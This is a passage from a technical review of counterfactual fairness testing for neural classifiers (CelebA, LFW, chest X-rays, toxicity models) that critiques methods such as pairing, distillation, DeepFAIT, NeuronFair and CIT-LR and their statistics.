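On CIFAR-10B, pairing almost eliminated the network's response to the noise but nearly doubled its response to contrast. The paired network's gap grew as noise and contrast occurred together more often. It depended on contrast more than the ordinary network did only when noise and contrast agreed more than 70% of the time. Jung and colleagues explain this by shortcuts, which are easy cues that help predict the label in the training data. A network that can no longer use one shortcut relies more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in image classifiers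 generally.

The hair experiment supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. The difference between 15.27% and 20.37% is about eight photographs out of 160, well within sampling error. Painting more blond hair onto a head also adds evidence for the correct label, so some flips may be reasonable responses to how much blond hair is visible.

Jung and colleagues report further supporting evidence only in their appendix. On the edited pictures in CelebA-CF, the ordinary network had a gap of 15.92 points and the pairing network had a gap of 62.82 points. The men in these pictures still have the hair of the women they were made from, so hair and face now conflict. A network that uses both should therefore have a smaller gap here, while one that uses hair but not face should still have a large gap, in the opposite direction. The sizes of the gaps fit this prediction, although each gap has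 a margin of error of roughly 15 points because there are so few blond men.

### Distillation and simpler remedies

If dependence on G is the problem, a remedy has to reduce it while keeping the flip rate low. Jung and colleagues do this with counterfactual knowledge distillation. In distillation, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is a network with ordinary training, f<sub>T</sub>, chosen because it seems to depend less on G than a pairing network does. For each pair, the student's target is the average of the teacher's two outputs:

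$$t_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_T(x_i) + f_T(x'_i)\big).$$

The loss penalizes any distance between the student's output for either picture and this target. Since both pictures have the same target, the student learns to produce similar outputs for them. It also inherits the teacher's weaker dependence on G. The full method also adds the pairing penalty.

Distillation reduced the CelebA gap from 47.10 to 13.23 points and the flip rate to 4.44%. These changes are far larger than the variation between runs. The choice of teacher mattered, as the theory predicts, and the gap was 34.49 with a pairing network as the teacher. On CIFAR-10B, a teacher trained on data without the link between noise and contrast reduced the gap further, from 7.30 to 4.01.

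Hair length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Compared with pairing, distillation halved the flips caused by hair edits but cut the gap by three quarters. If hair length were the only feature involved, the flips and the gap should have fallen by similar proportions.

Other methods did nearly as well on CelebA. Reweighting gives more weight in training to photographs from under-represented combinations of sex and label. MFD penalises differences between the network's internal representations of the two groups.

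| Training | CelebA accuracy | CelebA flip rate | CelebA gap | LFW accuracy | LFW flip rate | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 95.16 | 5.50 | 24.21 | 90.87 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| MFD with augmentation | 93.78 | 3.87 | 14.36 | 89.90 | 19.36 | 2.47 |
| Distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 89.26 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

MFD with augmentation had a slightly lower flip rate and higher accuracy than distillation on CelebA, and the difference between their gaps was well within the variation between runs. Distillation had a clear advantage only on LFW, where it more than halved the flip rate. On CelebA, reweighting alone nearly halved the flip rate and the gap, but lowered accuracy by 0.37 points. Jung and colleagues' claim that methods designed for group fairness have little effect on flips is therefore true on LFW but not on CelebA.

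Distillation lowered accuracy by 2.45 percentage points. A classifier that labeled every CelebA test photograph "not blond" would be 86.7% accurate, with no flips and no gap. The distilled network lost over a quarter of the ordinary network's accuracy advantage over that baseline.

### If hair length counts as part of sex

The main result depends on a causal assumption about hair. If sex means a social category, it affects how people wear their hair, so a correct edit would have to change the hair too. The network in the worked example would then have a flip rate of at least 42.5% and fail both the counterfactual test and the group test, so the two would no longer conflict. The pairing network's flips on the hair edits suggest that its flip rate on CelebA would also be well above 2.53% under this definition. Under either definition, the network misses blond men far more often than blond women,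 and pairing on these edits does not fix that.

Jung and colleagues also do not apply their distinction consistently. Makeup, like hair length, is associated with the visible signs of sex without being caused by them, yet the edit is allowed to change makeup but must preserve hair length. This could affect the LFW results in particular, because Denton and colleagues found that makeup alone can make a classifier predict a smile. Some of the 18% of LFW pairs that flipped may have flipped because the edit removed makeup. If the panel had rejected such pairs, the flip rate for the same network might have been lower.

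They chose hair length by intuition and later proposed a way to search for such features. They trained simple classifiers to read attributes from the pairing network's internal activations. Attributes that the classifiers read accurately and that are strongly associated with sex are candidates for G. The classifiers were more accurate for wearing a hat (73%) and having a fringe (68%) than for hair length (65%), and were close to chance for pale skin (51%). But hats and fringes are open to the same objection as hair length, since social conventions about men and women affect them too.

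CIFAR-10B avoids the objection because the researchers add both the random noise and the change of contrast, so the noise does not cause the change. On this dataset, the pairing network had a flip rate of 2% and a gap of 33 points.

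## Experiments on convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks

Jung and colleagues tested 18-layer convolutional networks. A recurrent network or a transformer trained on the same photographs might rely less on hair length, or more. A flip test can measure this for any of them, since it uses only the labels the network outputs. Other tests use the network's internals. Gradient search uses its derivatives, neuron selection compares its internal activations, and coverage measures record how much of its range of behaviour a set of test pictures has produced. These methods depend on the architecture, so the same figure can mean different things in two networks.

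### Units, layers and usable gradients

| Network | A layer | A unit | What weakens the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | A set of filters that slide across the picture | One filter, or one filter at one position | Many layers between the label and the pixels |
| Recurrent | A hidden state that the network updates at every step | One entry of the hidden state, with a new value at each step | Many steps as well as layers |
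| Transformer | A block that combines attention with a small feedforward network | One entry of one patch's vector, or one attention weight | Many blocks, although connections that skip layers help |

Testers count units differently even within one family of networks. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters. On a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, each filter produces a 4-by-4 grid of values, so the layer has 512 units if testers count filters, or 8,192 if they count values. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patch vectors plus a class token, an extra vector that the network uses to choose the label. Each of these 197 vectors has 768 entries, which makes 151,296 values per block.

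Many convolutional networks use units that output zero unless their input is positive, so each unit is clearly on or off. Vision transformers usually use a smoother function, GELU, whose output for negative inputs is small but not zero. A measure that counts the units that are on would need an arbitrary threshold for networks that use GELU.

A gradient-based search needs a gradient large enough to follow. With the usual training loss, the gradient's size at the output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The gradient is therefore 500 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5, and it may shrink further during backpropagation to the pixels. In a recurrent network that reads a portrait row by row from the top, the gradient for the hair passes through more steps than the gradient for the chin, so the search could miss changes to the hair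 for that reason alone.

Methods also transfer badly between network families. Qiang, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *Fairness-aware Vision Transformer via Debiased Self-Attention* that attacks designed for convolutional networks are not effective against vision transformers. Their own attack searches for individual image patches to perturb.

The gradient also has to tell the tester something about sex or race. Maughan, Ngong and Near (2022), in *Prediction Sensitivity*, propose a measure that needs no altered input at all. They train a second network h to predict the sensitive attribute, then multiply the sizes of its gradient and the test subject's gradient, feature by feature:

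$$PS(x) = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\right| \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

This measure would remove the need for an image editor, but Maughan and colleagues tested it only on small networks, using synthetic data and two tabular datasets. They treated a prediction as a violation if a second classifier, trained to be fairer, disagreed with it. On the tabular datasets, the measure ranked a violation above another record 66% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

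PS could easily mislead when applied to pixels. Suppose h has the gradient (1, 1) on two pixels and M has the gradient (1, −1). Brightening both pixels equally raises h's score for female and leaves M's output unchanged, yet PS is 2. Smile and sex classifiers both use the mouth, so such false alarms seem likely on faces.

### How DeepFAIT selects units

DeepFAIT, a framework that Zhang and colleagues built for images, combines edited pictures with white-box measures. They tested two convolutional networks. VGG-16 recognised 2,622 celebrities in the VGGFace collection with 97.28% accuracy, and ResNet-50 sorted the faces in FairFace into nine age groups with 96.08% accuracy.

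They trained CycleGAN to change gender using the CelebA dataset and to change race using BUPT-Transferface. Besides the round-trip penalty, the training loss rewards realistic pictures and penalises any change to the original. To stop CycleGAN from changing both attributes at once, they matched the pictures used for race training by gender and the pictures used for gender training by race.

The celebrity task fits this test poorly. The correct label is a name, so the network passes only if it still recognises a famous man after the edit makes him look like a woman. A flip may just mean that the picture no longer looks like him. Liang and colleagues avoided flips in face recognition for this reason. Predicting age is a better task because changing someone's sex should not change their age.

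To find units related to fairness, DeepFAIT proceeds as follows:

1. Edit the training photographs and record, for each unit, the absolute difference between its activations for the two pictures in a pair.
2. Divide the pairs into those that keep their label and those that flip.
3. Rank all the differences from smallest to largest, and add up the ranks in each group.
4. Compute the Kruskal-Wallis statistic H, which grows as the groups' average ranks move apart.

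With N pairs, of which n₀ keep their label and n₁ flip, and rank sums R₀ and R₁,

$$H = \frac{12}{N(N+1)}\left(\frac{R_0^2}{n_0} + \frac{R_1^2}{n_1}\right) - 3(N+1).$$

DeepFAIT selects the unit if H exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. For example, if three pairs keep their label, with differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two flip, with differences of 0.6 and 0.9, the rank sums are 6 and 9, and H is 3.0. DeepFAIT does not select this unit, even though both flipped pairs have larger differences than all the others, because five pairs are too few for H to reach the threshold.

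With many pairs, however, a unit can qualify even when its differences barely distinguish flipped pairs from unflipped ones. If 20,000 of 100,000 pairs flip, a unit qualifies even if a random flipped pair has a larger difference than a random unflipped pair only 50.5% of the time. Most units in the deepest layers qualified, and in some layers almost all did.

| Network and layer | Units | Selected for race | Selected for gender |
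|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last hidden layer (FC7) | 4,096 | 85% | 80% |
| VGG-16, layer before it (FC6) | 4,096 | 70% | 65% |
| VGG-16, last pooling layer | 512 | 98% | 96% |
| VGG-16, last convolutional layer | 512 | 98% | 96% |
| VGG-16, second-last convolutional layer | 512 | 100% | 99% |
| ResNet-50, five deepest layers listed | 512 to 2,048 each | 83% to 99% | 99% to nearly 100% |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most units pass and only a few have a strong association. In FC7, the highest H was 9,309 for race and 646 for gender, in different units.

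A unit with a high H may not represent race or sex. Larger edits to a picture shift most activations and are more likely to flip the label, so any unit that responds to the size of the edit will pass the selection. Repeating the selection with edits to something irrelevant, such as the background, would show how many units pass for this reason.

### What coverage means when most units qualify

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Low coverage means that a fault may lie in code that never ran. DeepFAIT adapts this idea by using five measures, each calculated for pairs of images. It divides the possible range of each measure into 1,000 bins, and coverage is the share of bins that contain at least one pair.

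The Tanimoto coefficient compares which units are on for the original and edited images. If three units are on for the original, three for the edited image, and two of these are on for both, the coefficient is 2/(3 + 3 − 2) = 0.5. The two distance measures use only the ten highest-ranked units in each layer, so the lack of selectivity matters mainly for the other three measures. The figures below are for gender in VGG-16's FC7 layer.

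| Measure | What it compares | Coverage by 10,000 pairs that kept their label | Coverage after adding pairs that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanimoto coefficient | Which units are on | 69.5% | 78.3% |
| Cosine similarity | The directions of the two lists of activations | 61.0% | 78.6% |
| Spearman correlation | The order of units from weakest to strongest | 34.3% | 42.5% |
| Absolute distance | The difference between one unit's two activations | 31.0% | 40.7% |
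| Relative distance | The ratio between one unit's two activations | 37.5% | 49.2% |

Adding a pair can never lower coverage, and extra pairs that kept their label would probably have raised it too. The increases therefore may not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that coverage detects discrimination. A fairer comparison would add equal numbers of flipped and unflipped pairs to the same starting set.

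Low coverage is also hard to interpret. Spearman correlation runs from −1 to 1, and two nearly identical portraits should rarely have a negative correlation, so about half of the bins may stay empty however thorough the test. In one of VGG-16's earlier convolutional layers, Tanimoto coverage was 0.2%, so all 10,000 pairs fell into two bins. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because later layers extract more information about identity. Another possible reason is that DeepFAIT counts a whole filter as one unit. Some part of almost any portrait will activate a given filter, so nearly the same filters are active for every picture.

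Another experiment tested whether coverage tracks fairness. It used 40 altered copies of VGG-16, ten made with each of four methods: adding random noise to weights, shuffling weights, switching units, and inverting activations. The copies' accuracy ranged from 94.00% to 97.28%. Depending on the copy, between 64.37% and 89.10% of the test pairs kept their label after a change of gender. The experiment then measured, for each copy, the coverage of 10,000 pairs that had kept their label.

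Coverage by the Tanimoto, cosine and Spearman measures correlated positively with fairness (at least 0.85), while coverage by the two distance measures correlated negatively (−0.69 and −0.90). Zhang and colleagues explain the positive correlations by saying that a fairer network tolerates larger internal differences, and the negative ones by saying that its units differ less. Each explanation is plausible, but they imply opposite effects of fairness, so together they could explain almost any result.

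The correlations have little practical use, because the tester must run the network on the edited pictures to find the pairs that kept their label, and that already gives the flip rate. All 40 copies came from one network, so the results may not hold for networks that learned different biases from their training data.

Coverage was more useful for choosing training pictures. Retraining on flipped pairs spread evenly across the range of cosine similarity improved the FairFace network's fairness by 5.15% more for race and 4.08% more for gender than retraining on randomly chosen pairs. Spreading the pairs by the Tanimoto coefficient instead did worse than random choice.

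### Adding the same noise to both pictures

DeepFAIT also generates new violations by adding identical noise to both pictures in a pair, making at most ten attempts. The noise is either random or follows the gradient, as in ADF's search on tabular data. The two noisy pictures still differ only by the edit, so it formally counts as individual discrimination if the network labels them differently.

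However, searching for noise that separates the two decisions can turn a tiny difference in scores into a violation. Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.50 gives the original a score of 0.80 and the edited picture 0.79. Noise that lowers both scores by 0.295 leaves them at 0.505 and 0.495, on opposite sides of the threshold. The scores still differ by only 0.01, which might come from the editor's redrawing. A tester who uses such noise should run the same search on pairs of originals and reconstructions. If these flip as often, the violations are not evidence that the classifier responds to race or sex.

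In *NeuronFair*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use noise for the sensitive attribute as well. They tested two convolutional face detectors, which only classify whether a picture contains a face. A VGG-16 network was trained on 60,000 CelebA faces and 60,000 non-face pictures, and a ResNet-50 on 10,000 LFW faces and 10,000 non-face pictures.

New layers, trained on top of the face detector's frozen convolutional layers, predicted a person's gender. To "change" that gender, a small amount of noise, computed from the gradient, was added to the picture until the prediction flipped. Further noise, the same for the original and altered pictures, then pushed the detector towards giving different answers for the two.

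NeuronFair concentrates its search on units that respond strongly when the attribute changes. It averages each unit's absolute activation difference over many pairs, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and chooses a threshold t so that the share of units above t equals t. In one census network the threshold was 0.33, so about a third of the layer's units qualified. This method selects far fewer units than a significance test on a large sample. NeuronFair computes its gradient from these units instead of the output, which shortens the path back to the input and avoids the weak gradient that occurs when the network is confident in its label. It flattens each convolutional layer, so every position of a filter counts as a separate unit.

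The table gives the number of violations and, in brackets, the share of distinct generated pictures that were violations.

| Photographs and attribute | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 1,087 (12%) | 2,895 (13%) | 10,578 (70%) |
| CelebA, race | 11,908 (34%) | 25,180 (60%) | 51,529 (90%) |
| LFW, gender | 1,204 (33%) | 1,105 (40%) | 3,950 (61%) |
| LFW, race | 2,269 (32%) | 5,304 (62%) | 5,457 (64%) |

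NeuronFair searches better than the methods designed for tabular data. But a viewer would see each of its pairs as the same face twice, with slight noise, rather than as one person shown as a man and as a woman. The gender layers also share the detector's convolutional layers, so noise that disturbs the gender layers will probably disturb the detector too. The violations are therefore evidence that the detector is sensitive to noise, but at best weak evidence that it discriminates.

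Zheng and colleagues suggest that race produced more violations because it depends mainly on skin colour, which is easy to manipulate. But small changes scattered over most of the pixels need not change anyone's skin colour, so the race predictor may have been easier to fool. Retraining on the violations cut the average activation difference by about 54% and lowered detection rates by less than 1%. Since the same kind of noise defined the differences, retraining may have improved robustness more than fairness.

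### Testing object recognition from the outside

*Distribution-aware Fairness Test Generation* (Rajan, Soremekun and colleagues, 2023) tests image recognition services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft by changing the input pictures and checking the outputs, without access to the networks. Its tool, DistroFair, first records how many objects of each class a service usually finds in similar pictures, and at what angles. It then inserts, deletes or rotates objects to produce unusual scenes. In one example, Microsoft's service found three cars in a street scene that contained 15, and only two after DistroFair added two cats.

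About 21% of the 112,000 generated images caused errors. In a study, 81 participants rated the altered images about 80% as realistic as real ones.

DistroFair compares error rates across classes of object, such as cars and traffic lights, so it does not test counterfactual fairness. It reports a fairness error when a class has an above-average error rate. At least one class must be above average unless all have exactly the same rate, so the tool will almost always report something. Rajan and colleagues counted fairness errors in 368 of 879 cases across the services, datasets and types of change. A test for discrimination could use the same black-box approach, but it would have to change a person in the scene and leave the objects unchanged.

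### Recurrent networks, tested on words

Text is easier to alter than a photograph because a comment may name the sensitive attribute outright. Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to recurrent networks that label online comments as toxic or not. They tested LSTM and GRU networks, whose gates control what the hidden state keeps from one word to the next. Each network had three layers of ten hidden units. The tester replaces a word such as "African" with every other value on a list, which has 160 entries for countries, and checks whether the label changes.

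When no replacement changes the label, ADF alters other words and tries again. It cannot add one to a word as it can to a number in a table, but the network represents each word as a list of 50 numbers, and these do have gradients. If g and g′ are the gradients for one word in the original comment and in the altered comment with the most different output, the word's impact is

$$\text{impact} = \max_k |g_k - g'_k|.$$

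ADF picks the word with the highest impact and replaces it with the one of its ten nearest neighbours whose direction best matches the gradient.

Nearest neighbours are often not synonyms. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the sensitive word is "African", and ADF replaces "Jews" elsewhere in the comment with "Gypsies". The candidates also included "Nazis" and "Christians". The altered comment mentions a different ethnic group, although this step should not have changed ethnicity.

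The architectures are best compared on the unaltered comments, before any search. The table gives the share of these comments for which at least one replacement of the sensitive word changed the label.

| Comments | Attribute | Number tested | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Country | 1,000 | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia | Ethnicity | 1,000 | 11.7% | 5.2% |
| Wikipedia | Race | 450 | 5.3% | 6.0% |
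| Wikipedia | Religion | 358 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| Jigsaw | Country | 1,000 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Jigsaw | Ethnicity | 1,000 | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Jigsaw | Race | 1,000 | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Jigsaw | Religion | 1,000 | 5.1% | 5.8% |

Here the data, the task and the method of changing the attribute are the same for both networks. The differences for ethnicity are too large to be sampling error, but the LSTM's predictions flip more often on Wikipedia and the GRU's flip more often on Jigsaw. Neither type is consistently fairer, and with only one network of each type per dataset, the differences could be due to chance in training.

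This evidence comes from words rather than images. DeepFAIT's image experiments covered only convolutional networks, and its developers name recurrent networks as a type still to test. Applying a flip test to a recurrent network that writes captions would also require a new definition of a flip. If an edit turns a man into a woman, the caption should change from "a man" to "a woman". The tester would have to ignore those words and compare the rest, for example to see whether "doctor" has become "nurse". Because such a network uses each word to choose the next, the correct change from "man" to "woman" might cause later words to change too.

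### Transformers, tested mostly on groups

Studies on reducing bias in vision transformers report many measurements, mostly about groups. Tian, Du and Shen (2024), in *FairViT*, divide the training photographs into ten parts, each containing one sensitive group, and learn a separate mask for each part. The masks strengthen or weaken the outputs of the attention heads, which are parallel units that compute separate attention weights. For a new photograph, whose group the network does not know, it uses a weighted sum of all the masks.

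*FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) leaves a pretrained ViT-B/16 unchanged and adds two small trainable branches, one for the task and one for the sensitive attribute. It then adds random noise to the sensitive-attribute branch's output before the classifier combines the two outputs.

Both papers trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, with sex as the sensitive attribute. In the table, the approval gap is the difference between men and women in the share of images the network labels "smiling", and the recognition gap is the difference in the share of real smiles it detects. Accuracy is in per cent and the gaps are in percentage points.

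| Source of the figures | Network | Accuracy | Approval gap | Recognition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 88.4 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| Tian and colleagues | FairViT | 94.3 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 89.6 | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Tang and colleagues | FairViT | 93.1 | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| Tang and colleagues | FairNVT | 93.1 | 9.1 | 0.7 |

None of these figures is a flip rate, and a flip rate can't be calculated from them. If the noise behind the pictures were independent of sex, FairNVT's approval gap of 9.1 points would mean a flip rate of at least 9.1%, but the rate could be as high as nearly 100% because roughly half the faces in CelebA are smiling. Training also cut the flip rate of Jung and colleagues' convolutional networks by three quarters without narrowing the gap between groups.

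Tang and colleagues also measured how well another network could predict a person's sex from the data that reaches the classifier. In the smile task its accuracy was 52.1%, little better than guessing. When they averaged the noisy branch over 50 random draws, accuracy rose to 92.5%, so the branch still contains information about sex. Even a representation that revealed nothing about sex across the whole population could change when a tester edits one person's picture.

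The noise also complicates a flip test, because FairNVT draws new noise for every prediction and the same photograph can receive different labels on two runs. A tester should use the same noise for both pictures in a pair, or run each original twice and report how often its label changes without any edit.

Qiang and colleagues' debiasing method comes closest to using counterfactual pairs. They first train a transformer to predict sex while ignoring the real task, such as recognising hair colour. They then add noise to the patches it relies on, which might show lipstick or eye shadow. They train a second transformer on both versions of each picture and penalise differences in its attention between the two versions. This penalty resembles Jung and colleagues' pairing penalty, but the altered picture does not show the person with another sex. The main fairness measures are again differences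 between groups.

### Comparing architectures fairly

Measuring the effect of architecture requires training each network on the same photographs for the same task, then testing all of them on the same edited pairs. Zhang and colleagues changed the network, the photographs and the task together when they moved from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. Zheng and colleagues kept the task but changed the photographs. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained the same architecture on two datasets. The comparison of LSTM and GRU holds everything else fixed, but both networks are recurrent and the inputs are words.

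Coverage figures cannot replace such an experiment. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues used DeepImportance, an older measure that counts combinations of activation levels among a network's most important units. On image pairs that kept their label after a gender edit, its coverage was 0.93% for VGG-16 and 26.56% for ResNet-50. But VGG-16 had 131,072 possible combinations and ResNet-50 only 1,024, so the pairs produced about 1,220 combinations in VGG-16 and 272 in ResNet-50. VGG-16 therefore showed more kinds of behaviour despite its much lower coverage.

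Comparing results from different papers is also unreliable. FairViT's approval gap for smiles was 12.1 points in its own paper but 15.7 in Tang and colleagues' tests, which used the same method, dataset and task. A 3.6-point difference between a published convolutional network and a published transformer may therefore come from details of training and evaluation rather than architecture.

Pretraining also makes it harder to compare architectures. Developers often train a vision transformer on a very large collection of pictures before adapting it to faces, so it may have learned associations that a convolutional network trained only on CelebA did not. Auditors have also run counterfactual pairs through released vision-language models, many of which contain a vision transformer, but those models differ in training data as well as design. Until researchers control for these differences, we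 can't say whether convolutional networks, recurrent networks or transformers are more likely to flip their predictions when a person's sex or race changes. A tester has to measure the flip rate of the specific trained network being tested.

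## Statistical tests and certificates: how often they are right

A measured flip rate is rarely zero, even for a network that ignores the sensitive attribute, because the editor also changes other parts of the picture. A tester who wants a verdict therefore needs a rule for how much disagreement to accept. A statistical test applies such a rule to a sample of pictures, and researchers can measure how often it errs on networks whose correct verdict they know. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee, usually for one photograph at a time, that the label stays the same over a range of edits. Researchers have developed both tests and certificates for images.

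### How CIT-LR tests a diagnostic model

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, proposed a test called CIT-LR for networks that diagnose chest X-rays, with self-reported race as the sensitive attribute. It rests on three assumptions:

- Each X-ray depends on the race label a and on other factors z, such as anatomy and imaging conditions, which are independent of a.
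- Some function can approximately recover z from the X-ray.
- A diffusion model can learn both to recover z and to redraw the X-ray from z and any race label.

The independence assumption is as doubtful for hospital data as for collections of portraits. If race is associated with the scanner, the generator may change traces of the scanner in the image along with the race label, and CIT-LR could flag a classifier that responds only to those traces. Recovering z also does not make the counterfactual identifiable.

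The test proceeds as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder to compress each X-ray into a latent code of 8,192 numbers, and a diffusion model to denoise such codes for a given race label.
2. Train another network to shift each code in the direction that removes the most information about race.
3. For each test X-ray, add noise to the shifted code, then denoise and decode it once for each label (Black, white and Asian).
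4. Run the classifier on the three redrawn X-rays.
5. Use a paired t-test to decide whether its outputs depend on the label.

For the last step, write g(a, z) for the classifier's expected output on the X-ray redrawn with label a, and h(z) for the average of g over the labels. Ŷ is the classifier's prediction. The test compares the averages of Ŷg and Ŷh, whose difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} g(A,Z)] - \mathbb{E}[\hat{Y} h(Z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(g(A,Z) - h(Z))^2\big].$$

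Suppose a patient's three X-rays get disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Their average is 0.8, and the squared deviations from it are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. If the labels have equal weight, the patient adds the average of these squares, 0.02, to the total. Squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and the total is zero only if practically every patient gets the same output under every label.

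The revised preprint and the journal version print a different formula, whose right side multiplies each prediction by its own expected output and sums the results over all the labels. A classifier that finds disease in every X-ray is perfectly invariant, but with three labels the left side would equal 1 and the right side 3. A test based on that formula would flag nearly every classifier. The reported results don't show this, so the software presumably computes something closer to the version above.

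### A trial with known answers

To measure how often the test is right, Ma and colleagues needed to know in advance how each classifier depended on the attribute, so they generated six datasets from their own equations. A binary attribute A determines which of two matrices transforms a list of 32 numbers at each step, and the classifier takes the result as input. The true label depends only on the starting numbers, which A does not affect. Because the equations are known, rerunning them with the other value of A gives the true counterfactual.

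Ma, Quinzan and colleagues then trained 1,000 standard classifiers, including decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks. They scored each one by the share of cases in which setting A leaves the expected prediction unchanged, and counted classifiers scoring at least 0.8 as fair. In the journal version, *AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026), they report that CIT-LR flagged 96.1% of the biased classifiers and 22.0% of the fair ones.

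A t-test at the 5% level should flag only about 5% of classifiers that are exactly invariant. Part of the excess over 5% arises because the definition of "fair" includes classifiers that are not exactly invariant. A classifier with a score of 0.85 responds to the attribute in 15% of cases, so a test of exact invariance should reject it. Errors in estimating g and h may account for the rest.

The experiment tests the statistical part of CIT-LR on lists of numbers, not images, so its error rates don't include any error that an X-ray generator would add.

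### What a positive result means

A hospital that receives a positive result wants to know how likely the classifier is to be biased. That also depends on π, the share of biased classifiers among those tested:

$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.961\,\pi}{0.961\,\pi + 0.220\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Of 1,000 classifiers, 200 are biased. The test flags 192 of the biased classifiers and 176 of the 800 fair ones, so only 52% of the flagged classifiers are biased.

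| Share of classifiers that are biased | Flagged classifiers that are biased | Passed classifiers that are fair |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 52% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 81% | 95.2% |

At these error rates, a pass is therefore more informative than a failure. Nobody knows what share of the classifiers used in hospitals are biased, so the table gives a range of possibilities, not an estimate. Repeating the test on the same classifier may not help much, because a flaw in the generator would produce the same mistake again.

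### The results on chest X-rays

Ma and colleagues applied the test to two public X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each collection, they trained ten convolutional architectures to recognise five conditions, such as an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, and kept ten versions of each architecture.

| Collection | Classifiers | Strongly biased ones flagged | Least biased ones flagged |
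|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 100 | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 100 | 95.7% | 14.7% |

If 20% of classifiers were biased, 61% to 62% of the flagged classifiers would be biased. But the rates describe only classifiers at the two extremes, and those in between are presumably harder to judge. The ten versions of each architecture had similar training and accuracy, so the 100 classifiers provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones would. The rates are also averages over the five conditions. If errors were independent, a hospital that tested a fair classifier on all five conditions would get at least one false alarm 56% of the time on CheXpert.

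A more basic problem is that the reference score for X-rays comes from the same generator as the test. Since real X-rays have no true counterfactuals, Ma and colleagues compute the score from the generator's latent code. If the generator removes signs of disease whenever it changes the label, the score will be low and the test will flag the classifier, but both will be wrong. The detection rates therefore show that the t-test recovers a property of the generated X-rays, but not that it detects real bias. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a proxy with limited ability to capture true causal effects.

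In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) made images of coloured digits using four causal graphs they had chosen, so they knew the true distribution and could compare generated counterfactuals with it. Applying CIT-LR to classifiers of such digits would test the statistics and an image generator together.

### Checks on the generator

Ma and colleagues checked the generator in several ways. AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

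| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Redrawn X-rays that a race classifier assigns to the requested group | 88.7% to 93.7% |
| AUC for telling real X-rays from redrawn ones, label unchanged | 0.51 to 0.52 |
| The same, label changed | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| AUC for telling two racial groups apart, real X-rays | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| The same, after redrawing one group with the other's label | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| AUC for predicting race from the original latent code | 0.79 to 0.89 |
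| The same, from the shifted code | 0.50 to 0.55 |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with the reported settings, which give the shift a total length of 0.001. If the 8,192 numbers in a code are typically about 1 in size, the code's length is about 90, and the shift changes it by roughly one part in 90,000. Such a change might cause errors in a network trained beforehand, but Ma and colleagues trained new networks on the shifted codes, which should still have contained nearly all the original information. Either the paper reports the wrong setting or the codes are on an unusually small scale.

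The checks also cover race and realism but not disease, so an X-ray can pass them even when the edit has hidden a patch of fluid in the lung. Ma and colleagues describe a failure of this kind, in which a classifier mistakes anatomical artefacts for disease, and recommend that radiologists inspect the images. Radiologists cannot confirm a change of race from an X-ray, but they can judge whether the diagnosis should still be the same.

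### Why the group tests disagree

For comparison, Ma and colleagues ran t-tests of demographic parity and of equal prediction rates among patients with the same true diagnosis. For two conditions in CheXpert, enlarged heart and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), these tests rejected almost all of the classifiers with a reference score of at least 0.8. Ma and colleagues consider this a weakness of the group tests.

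The rejections may be correct about a different property. Demographic parity can fail just because a disease is more common in one group. In both collections, all ten architectures also recognised an enlarged heart less well in Black patients than in white patients, with AUCs 0.04 to 0.10 lower on CheXpert. As with hair colour and sex, a nearly invariant classifier can still have such a gap, so a hospital that relied on CIT-LR alone could miss it.

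### A significant effect may be tiny

The paired t-test asks whether the difference is exactly zero. It does not ask whether the difference is large enough to matter. To see how sample size drives the verdict, take a simpler test that compares a classifier's average disease probability under two race labels. If the average difference over n patients is d and its standard deviation is s, the statistic is

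$$t = \frac{d}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

and the test rejects invariance when t is above about 2 or below about −2.

| Classifier | Average difference (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Patients | t | 95% interval (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 100 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 | Pass |
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Fail |
| B | 3 | 20 | 100 | 1.5 | −0.9 to 6.9 | Pass |

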